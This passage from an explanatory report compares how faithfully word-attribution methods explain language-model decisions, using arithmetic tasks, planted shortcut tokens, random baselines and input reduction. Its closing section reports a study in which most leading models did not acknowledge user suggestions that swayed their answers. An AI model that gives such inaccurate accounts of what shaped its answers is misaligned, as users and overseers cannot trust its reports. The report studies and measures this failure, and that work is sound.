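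The answers these tests treat as correct are only approximate. A positive review can contain a negative sentence, and in "few if any events in history", the word "few" is a good clue that a plural verb will follow. Poerner and colleagues therefore advise against taking the percentages at face value, but argue that comparisons between methods remain valid.

### Addition and subtraction

Arras and colleagues removed this uncertainty by testing occlusion and CD on arithmetic. Their LSTMs read a sequence of number pairs, and one number in each pair is zero. The non-zero number is in the first slot at two random positions, a and b, and in the second slot everywhere else. Depending on the task, the network has to add the numbers at a and b or subtract the later one from the earlier one, and ignore the rest. A single unit is enough for this. The researchers trained 50 networks for each task, and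 all were almost perfectly accurate.

For addition, the correct scores are the two numbers themselves, with zero everywhere else. Occlusion, CD, LRP and gradient times input all passed. Their scores correlated above 0.999 with the two numbers, and each method gave at least 99.6 per cent of the credit to the right positions.

For subtraction, scores should rise with the first number and fall as the second one grows, so the ideal correlations are 1 and −1.

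| Method | Correlation with first number | Correlation with second number | Share of credit at the two positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.99 | −0.99 | 99% |
| Gradient times input | 0.98 | −0.99 | 98% |
| Occlusion | 0.99 | −0.69 | 25% |
| CD | −0.26 | −0.50 | 49% |

Both of this report's methods failed, in different ways. Occlusion may have failed because it replaced the input at every position with a pair of zeros, which never occurs in the training data. Such a pair can have no effect on a network that only adds, but it may affect one that has to keep track of order. Arras and colleagues suggest instead that occlusion fails because the network was always given two relevant numbers in training and doesn't work properly when one is missing. That is less likely, because it can't explain why three quarters of the credit went to other positions, where removing the input leaves both relevant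 numbers in place.

Arras and colleagues suspect that the gates were close to their limits of 0 and 1, which makes CD's split between the parts inaccurate. CD's rule for products may also be a cause. To subtract, the network must treat the second number differently because another number came before it, but CD's 2018 rule assigns every product of the two to the remainder instead of the second number. The result for LRP fits this explanation, because the successful version assigns all credit to the content and none to the gates. Three versions that shared credit with the gates failed even at addition, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.51. Jumelet and colleagues' variant of CD credits a word for content that other words help to let through, so it might do better, but Arras and colleagues tested only the original.

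The deletion and subtraction tests rank the methods in opposite ways. CD scored 92 on deletion but failed subtraction, while gradient times input passed subtraction despite scoring only 66 on deletion. Subtraction is a far simpler task than sentiment, and Arras and colleagues call it a necessary test but not a sufficient one. A method that misreads a one-unit network may still find influential words in a film review, but finding them gives less reason to trust the size and sign of each score.

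### Planted shortcuts

Networks trained on language do more than arithmetic, and a test can plant a known rule in one of those instead. Delaunay stated such rules in a prompt. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, had the network learn them in training:

1. Copy some of the training texts, insert artificial tokens that occur nowhere else, and let those tokens decide the label.
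2. Add the copies to the original data, which makes the dataset 20 per cent larger, and train a classifier on the mixture.
3. Check that this classifier gets nearly every text with a planted rule right, and that a classifier trained on the original data is right only half the time.
4. Count how many of the top-scored tokens are the planted ones.

Step 3 establishes which tokens the classifiers depend on, because the trained classifiers were at least 99.7 per cent accurate on the planted texts and only the artificial tokens indicated the label.

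The researchers used three kinds of rule. In the simplest, one token determines the label. In the second, that token determines the label only if another special token is also present. In the third, the label depends on which of two tokens comes first. The researchers did not test occlusion or CD. The most similar method they tested was LIME, which, like occlusion, removes words. The table shows the percentage of top-scored tokens that were planted, for short film reviews.

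| Network and method | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM: size of the gradient | 95 | 50 | 51 |
| LSTM: gradient times input | 100 | 76 | 92 |
| LSTM: integrated gradients | 100 | 87 | 71 |
| LSTM: LIME | 100 | 84 | 85 |
| BERT: size of the gradient | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| BERT: gradient times input | 29 | 58 | 31 |
| BERT: integrated gradients | 71 | 58 | 71 |
| BERT: LIME | 98 | 88 | 77 |

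(Integrated gradients starts from the unknown-word token for the LSTM and the mask token for BERT. LIME uses 3,000 altered copies and the unknown-word token.)

The two simplest gradient methods rank in opposite order on the two networks. The size of the gradient is nearly perfect on BERT but finds only about half the tokens of a two-token rule on the LSTM. Gradient times input does well on the LSTM and very badly on BERT. Each figure comes from a single training run, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. LIME is the only one of the four methods that does reasonably well on both networks.

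LIME's results also depended on how words were removed. Replacing them with the unknown-word token worked better than using the mask token in most cases, and deleting them was worse on average than either. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the mask token did worse than the unknown-word token because it never appeared during BERT's fine-tuning, whereas the unknown-word token did, partly because their training procedure inserted it at random.

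Leave-one-out might do worse on this test than LIME did. In about half of the planted texts, the review's own sentiment agrees with the planted label, so the classifier may give the same answer when the token is removed. Bastings and colleagues also tried texts in which the planted label always contradicts the review, and got very similar results for their four methods. Leave-one-out should identify the token more easily in those texts.

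Madsen and colleagues consider planted shortcuts the most valid of the earlier tests, but point out that a classifier may behave quite differently on texts without them. A method that passes such a test can detect this kind of shortcut, but its scores may still be inaccurate for an ordinary review.

### Random baselines under two replacements

In March 2026, Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, returned to removal tests with two precautions. They compare each explanation with random ones on the same text, and they repeat the test with a second replacement. The procedure keeps the top-scored 20 per cent of tokens and removes the rest, so it measures a form of sufficiency:

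retained signal = (s(kept tokens) − s(empty text)) / (s(full text) − s(empty text))

Here s is the model's score for its original prediction. In one of their examples, "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", the full text scores 0.78 and an empty text scores 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, so the retained signal is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. They then do the same with 50 random sets of two words. If the explanation retains more signal than 46 of them, its win rate is 92 per cent.

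The second replacement fills the gaps with tokens from other texts in the dataset, after filtering out most tokens that would reveal a label. In the same example it lowers the retained signal to 0.39 and the win rate to 68 per cent.

Basu and Chakraborty applied the test to attention and gradient scores from seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on four English datasets. They tested neither occlusion nor CD. The table shows some of the win rates for attention. Random scores would achieve 50 per cent.

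| Model and dataset | Other tokens deleted | Other tokens replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 86% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1, long film reviews (IMDB) | 53% | 75% |
| DeepSeek, short film reviews (SST-2) | 62% | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 77% | 78% |

In 5 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, whether attention passed the 55 per cent threshold depended on the replacement. The replacement can also change which method scores higher. For Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, attention scored 86 per cent and gradients 84 per cent when the test deleted tokens, but attention scored 43 per cent and gradients 83 per cent when it replaced them.

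The results were much worse with a mask-like replacement. On GPT-2, attention's win rate fell from 60 per cent when words were deleted to 13 per cent when the unknown-word token replaced them. The researchers conclude that masking makes such models produce degenerate outputs, which supports Delaunay's preference for deletion in decoder models.

They also report that explanations were worse than random in 18 of 56 cases under deletion, 14 of which involved gradients. That count makes the problem look worse than it is, because it includes every win rate below 50 per cent, even 49.6, and about half of the 56 would have fallen below that line if all the scores had been random. Some cases are clear failures, such as gradients on GPT-2 for sentence pairs, where the win rate was 29.5 per cent. In some film reviews, gradients from Llama 3.1 highlighted the word "a" and none of the adjectives.

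On BERT they included LIME, the method in the study most similar to occlusion. On short film reviews, LIME ranked first of four methods and beat random sets by a statistically significant margin in 11 per cent of the texts. On long reviews it ranked third and did not beat random sets significantly in any text, whereas the size of the gradient did in 57 per cent.

The random comparison matters because a raw comprehensiveness value can be high for any explanation. In a separate experiment on steps of written reasoning, one model had a comprehensiveness of 0.95, but the chosen steps beat random ones only 19 per cent of the time, because removing almost any step damaged the answer. DeYoung and colleagues had also reported results for random scores, but as an average for readers to compare by eye, not as a test on each text.

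Basu and Chakraborty found no connection between faithfulness and plausibility either. Across three models, the correlation between an explanation's win rate and its overlap with the words people had marked was below 0.04 in absolute value.

### Occlusion on six language models

A comparison from May 2026 does include occlusion. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, explain a model's whole written response to a prompt, not a choice between classes. They propose a new score for each token of the prompt:

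score(i) = ln [ P(response | prompt) / (sum over w of P(w | rest of prompt) × P(response | prompt with w at i)) ]

If the response has a probability of 0.30 with the actual token and 0.03 on average over the substitutes, the score is ln 10, or 2.3. This is the method of averaging over likely substitutes, except that the model under study also proposes the substitutes. Decoder models predict each word only from the words before it, so the researchers use Bayes' rule to account for the words after the gap. They weight each substitute by how likely it is after the preceding words, multiplied by how likely the following words are once it fills the gap.

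The new score shares the main property of the older averaging methods, in that tokens scoring near zero were mostly those that the rest of the prompt made easy to guess. The new score takes far more computation than leave-one-out, because each position requires a calculation for every entry in the model's vocabulary.

Shilpika and colleagues compared the new score with occlusion, LIME, two gradient methods and ReAgent, which replaces tokens with plausible alternatives, on six models with between 137 million and 1.7 billion parameters. They measured comprehensiveness, sufficiency, a deletion curve and infidelity, which is the squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict and the actual change when the prompt is altered at random. The new score was better than the others or close to them in most cases.

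This comparison adds little to the evidence about occlusion. All four measures alter the prompt and record the change in output, so they favour methods that do the same. The comparison also used only seven prompts, one of which relies on the false premise that Einstein visited Mars, and it did not include CD.

### Where the rankings agree and where they reverse

The most consistent finding is that the size of the gradient did badly on LSTMs that judge sentiment, in all four studies that tried it. It achieved 35 per cent of occlusion's effect in the deletion test of Arras and colleagues, and 7.6 per cent of the possible area in recursive retraining. It found half of the tokens in the two-token rules of Bastings and colleagues. In Poerner and colleagues' test on Yelp, it scored 67 per cent of the points, compared with 70 per cent for choosing a word at random. LRP that gives no credit to the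 gates did well in both tests on LSTMs.

These agreements don't carry over to other networks or tasks. Gradient size found planted tokens in BERT almost perfectly, and it did well with an LSTM on an artificial reading task. Integrated gradients moved from last place to first on the same sentence pairs when RoBERTa replaced the LSTM. A ranking of methods on one network is therefore weak evidence about their ranking on another, even for the same kind of text.

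Arras and colleagues made the only direct comparison of occlusion and CD among these studies. The two methods did equally well on addition, both failed on subtraction, and CD did slightly worse in a deletion test that favours occlusion. Leave-one-out also beat CD in Chen and colleagues' deletion test on film reviews, which has the same bias. None of the tests in this section applied CD to a transformer. Delaunay's test with planted code words is still the best evidence on how occlusion performs on current models when the right answer is known.

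## What word scores leave out about a model's reasoning

Deletion tests remove the highest-scored words first. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) instead uses input reduction, which repeatedly removes the lowest-scored word as long as the model's answer stays the same. The remaining words should be the ones that matter most.

### Removing the unimportant words

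Feng and colleagues tested three models built around LSTMs. One finds the answer to a question in a paragraph (the SQuAD dataset), one labels sentence pairs (SNLI), and one answers questions about photographs (VQA). They shortened only the question or the second sentence, leaving the paragraph, first sentence or photograph intact. To save computation, they estimated each leave-one-out score from the output's sensitivity to the word. These estimates selected the same words for removal as actual deletion did. They also tried several removal orders in parallel to find the shortest text that left the model's answer unchanged.

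| Dataset | Original text | What remained | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | What did Tesla spend Astor's money on? | did | 0.78 → 0.91 |
| SNLI | Two man is dancing on the street | dancing | 0.98 → 0.71 |
| VQA | What color is the flower? | flower? | 0.83 → 0.82 |

The reduced texts averaged 2.3 words on SQuAD, 1.5 on SNLI and 2.3 on VQA. Feng and colleagues show the original lengths only as a distribution, but the three examples above had 7, 7 and 5 words before reduction.

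They then gave people 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. One group saw the original texts and another saw the reduced ones. The last column of the table shows the results after a remedy described below.

| Task | People's accuracy, original | People's accuracy, reduced | Reduced, after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a paragraph | 81% | 32% | 52% |
| Sentence pair: one follows from the other | 76% | 28% | 32% |
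| Sentence pair: neutral | 55% | 53% | 51% |
| Sentence pair: contradiction | 76% | 61% | 64% |
| Question about a photograph | 76% | 41% | 52% |

(The figures for paragraphs measure overlap with the correct answer.)

When people had to choose between a reduced text and one of the same length with random words removed, they preferred the reduced text only about half the time.

The remedy trains the model to be unsure about reduced texts. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned each model to maximise

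(sum of ln p(correct answer) over ordinary texts) + λ × (sum of the output's entropy over reduced texts)

Entropy is highest when the model gives every answer the same probability, and λ sets the weight of the second term. Accuracy on ordinary texts changed by at most 0.7 points. The average reduced text grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words on SQuAD, but only from 1.5 to 2.2 on SNLI and from 2.3 to 2.9 on VQA. The question about Tesla now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", which a person can at least interpret. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened texts did not help.

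Feng and colleagues blame the models rather than the scores. In one example, a paragraph describes where two football teams practised, and the question asks about the Broncos. Removing "Broncos" from the question left the model's confidence at about 0.9, even though nobody could then tell which team was meant. A low score for "Broncos" is therefore accurate and could alert a developer to the problem.

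This defence works when the problem appears at the first deletion. If it appears only after several, the leave-one-out scores for the full text don't reveal it. The scores can also change abruptly between deletions. In another question, "advertisement" went from the highest leave-one-out score to the lowest after one supposedly unimportant word was removed. The model here is not adding up fixed contributions from each word, as a heat map suggests.

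A nonsensical remainder also doesn't prove that the model was behaving erratically. A question reduced to "did" is out of distribution, and these models had to give some answer. But the remaining words may also be cues that the model learned from its training data. A different network, given 150 reduced SNLI sentences, made the same prediction for 81 per cent of them. The second sentences in SNLI are known to contain clues to the label, so some single words may really predict it. People's accuracy on reduced texts measures whether the remaining words are enough for a person to choose the right label, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

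### Different splits with the same total

Contextual decomposition (CD) avoids damaged texts, and its two parts always add up to the output. But many splits have that property. In the earlier example of a ReLU that receives 2 from a phrase and −3 from the rest of the text, four rules divide the output of 0 differently:

| Rule | Phrase | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Average over both orders of adding the inputs, as in the original CD | 1 | −1 |
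| What the phrase does alone, as in Singh and colleagues' version | 2 | −2 |
| The effect of removing the phrase, as in occlusion | 0 | 0 |
| Average over sampled contexts, as in Jin and colleagues' version | 1.33 | −1.33 |

(The last row assumes that the rest of the text contributes −3, 0 and 1 in three samples.)

Each row sums to 0 because the remainder is the output minus the phrase's share. A rule that scored each phrase by its number of letters would pass the same check.

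The scores can add up to the network's output even when they are plainly wrong. Suppose a network computes a + b as ReLU(a + b + 10) − 10. If a is 1 and b is −3, the output is −2, and the obvious scores are 1 and −3. Singh and colleagues' rules first assign a quarter of the bias of 10 to a, because its absolute value is a quarter of the two inputs' combined absolute values. This raises a's part to 3.5 and b's to 4.5. The rules then divide the second bias of −10 in proportion to these new parts, so a ends up with 3.5 − 4.375 = −0.875 and b with −1.125. The total is still −2, but a's score is negative even though a raises the output.

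Conversely, scores that don't add up can still rank words well. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, applied integrated gradients to a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. In theory, the scores should add up to the change in output between an empty input and the real one. Abrupt switches between sub-networks broke this rule, and the median gap was between 47 and 121 per cent of the change, depending on how finely Nguyen calculated the scores. Deleting tokens in order of their scores still worked better than deleting them at random for 91 per cent of the outputs tested. The size of the gap correlated only weakly with how well the ranking did (−0.26).

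### The impossibility theorems

Adding up correctly can't guarantee that a score answers a user's question either. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for scores with two properties:

- **Complete:** the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on a baseline, such as an empty input or the training data.
- **Linear:** if the model just adds up a separate function of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

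Shapley values and, under mild conditions, integrated gradients have both properties.

The theorems concern questions about a model's behaviour near the actual input, such as whether the output rises or falls when one feature increases slightly. They assume that the feature can vary continuously and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. They also assume that the set of possible models includes ones that behave in any chosen way within that range and follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition.

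Under these assumptions, no test based only on the scores can reliably distinguish a falling model from a rising one. In the worst case, the test is no more likely to report "falling" for a falling model than for a rising one, so it does no better than a coin toss.

Suppose a model f has one input, with an actual value of 0 and a baseline of 2. Completeness fixes the score at f(0) − f(2), whatever values f takes in between. The score therefore doesn't determine how the model behaves between −1 and 1, which is what the user wants to know.

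| Model | f(−1) | f(0) | f(1) | f(2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rises between −1 and 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B: falls between −1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| C: flat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D: same as A between −1 and 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −5 | 5 |

Models A, B and C behave differently but have the same score, while A and D have different scores even though they behave identically in the range that matters. In the general proof, Bilodeau and colleagues likewise fix the model's behaviour near the actual value, then change the slope of the straight line outside that range to give the score any value they want. Linearity lets them do this for one feature of a model with many.

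The theorem covers the worst possible model, and attribution methods might work better on trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images. The experiments did not include text.

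Word deletion fits the first assumption poorly, because a word is either present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to discrete features with more than a few possible values, which could cover the many words that might stand in one position. The proof doesn't cover the choice between keeping a word and deleting it, but classifiers that follow different rules can still have identical Shapley values in that case, as the two toy classifiers showed.

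Leave-one-out scores need not add up to any particular total, so the method is not complete. The theorem therefore doesn't formally apply to it, but the counterexamples do. Replacing the input in the table with the baseline value again changes the output by f(0) − f(2), so A, B and C still get the same score. Leave-one-out measures exactly how the output changes under the replacement it uses, but that doesn't guarantee anything about other changes to the text.

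CD doesn't meet the conditions either, because its word scores don't have to add up to the score of the whole text. The a + b network shows that CD can also violate linearity, since a would score 1 if the network received a alone. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to CD, but that doesn't make CD any more reliable.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and then testing the model directly. They prove that enough evaluations at random points near the input will reveal whether a feature matters, if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. In their example, a user wants to know whether changing ten features by up to 5 per cent can change the output by more than 1 per cent. About 20,000 evaluations, which would take eight minutes at 24 milliseconds each, detect such an effect more than 90 per cent of the time and never report one that doesn't exist.

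The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of features. Deletion is easier to test exhaustively, since ten words can be kept or deleted in only 1,024 combinations. A nurse who wants to know whether a triage decision would change without one particular word needs only one extra run of the model.

### When the model writes before it answers

One extra run may not be enough if the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Many current models do this, unlike the decision models that Delaunay tested, and they use the reasoning as input for the answer. A word in the prompt can therefore affect the answer directly or by changing what the model writes.

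Let x be the prompt, r the written reasoning and y the answer. The overall probability of an answer is

p(y | x) = sum over r of p(r | x) × p(y | x, r)

Removing a word from the input x changes both the probability that the model generates a given piece of reasoning and the probability of the answer given x and that reasoning. If someone keeps the original reasoning and recalculates only the probability of the answer, the comparison leaves out the first change.

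Suppose a triage note contains a blood pressure of 68/40. The model writes that the patient may be in shock and then answers "immediate". With invented numbers, the probability of "immediate" might be:

| | Reasoning written from the full note | Reasoning written without the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Full note | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Reading deleted | 0.96 | 0.35 |

If the original reasoning is kept, deleting the reading lowers the probability by only 0.02, because the text still mentions shock. If the model writes new reasoning from the shortened note, the probability falls by 0.63, so a low score with the reasoning held fixed doesn't mean the reading was unimportant. The second difference in this table is −0.33, so the reading and the sentence about shock act like duplicate words.

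A related mistake, which Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy, is to conclude from high scores on the model's own text that the prompt mattered little. To measure how large those scores can be, Nguyen had the mixture-of-experts model answer 120 factual questions in at most 16 tokens, then used integrated gradients to explain each token of the answer. The part of the answer already written received 29 per cent of the total credit and the question 25 per cent. Most of the rest went to formatting tokens. The answers contained no long reasoning, so these shares may be quite different for models that write several paragraphs before answering.

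Nguyen then held the generated text fixed and scored only the prompt. The new ranking of prompt tokens had a correlation of 0.63 with the old one, and on average 56 per cent of the top five tokens were the same. The output scale doesn't affect leave-one-out rankings, but it did change the rankings from integrated gradients. Those for probability and log-probability had a correlation of 0.47.

Nguyen proposes that anyone who publishes such scores should state what quantity the scores explain, what stays fixed, which part of the output they concern, how the model generates it, and which tokens can receive credit. A test of the scores should use the same settings. To test scores for a whole response, Nguyen would change the prompt and recalculate the probability of the original response, because generating a new one would test something different. But a patient who asks whether the decision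 would have been different needs the new response.

### Checking what a model reports about itself

A model that writes text can also generate a description of the information it used, but that description may be plausible without being accurate. Madsen and colleagues give the same warning about written reasoning, which may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

In *Did the Model Use That?* (October 2026), Zhou, Sang and colleagues used removal to check a model's statements about what information it had relied on. They added a user's suggested answer to each of 1,708 factual questions and told the model to end with a line naming any information it had relied on. They then removed the suggestion and ran the model four more times. A suggestion counted as influential if the model had adopted it but gave that answer in at most one of the four new runs. It counted as non-influential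 if the model had not adopted it, or if the model gave the same answer in at least three of the new runs anyway. They left out the cases in between.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on influential suggestions and the accuracy on non-influential ones, so guessing gives 0.50. Eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. These are some of the results:

| Model | Influential suggestions acknowledged | Non-influential suggestions credited | Balanced accuracy |
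|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Nine of the eleven models acknowledged between 1 and 31 per cent of the suggestions that influenced them. GPT-5 mini acknowledged most of the suggestions that influenced it, but it credited suggestions that had made no difference almost as often.

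Zhou and colleagues also trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to make accurate statements. They took each model's own responses, corrected only the final line to match the result of the removal test, and fine-tuned the model on them. On a smaller test set, balanced accuracy rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. When they instead trained one of these models to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning, the training did not carry over to the final line, which is the statement users see. Balanced accuracy was 0.74 in the reasoning and 0.50 in the final line.

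The headline figures make the trained models look better than they are. A rule that attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two match scores between 0.76 and 0.89 without examining the model. The cases where they match are harder, because a user can't tell whether the model would have given the same answer without the suggestion. On these cases, three of the trained models scored between 0.74 and 0.82, up from between 0.49 and 0.68. This is better evidence that they had learned to report whether the answer depended on the suggestion, not just whether it matched.

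The improvement also depended on the kind of information in the training examples. After training only on user suggestions, one model became worse at reporting its reliance on search results, and its balanced accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.53. Training on four kinds of information raised that accuracy to 0.84.

Removing a suggestion is an imperfect way to judge these statements. If the suggestion strengthens an answer the model would have given anyway, removing it doesn't change the answer, so it is classed as non-influential, just as leave-one-out gives a duplicate word a score of zero. The model may still have used the suggestion internally. But removal does measure whether the answer is independent of the suggestion, which is what some users want to know. Zhou and colleagues advise running the test alongside the model's own statements when the stakes are high.
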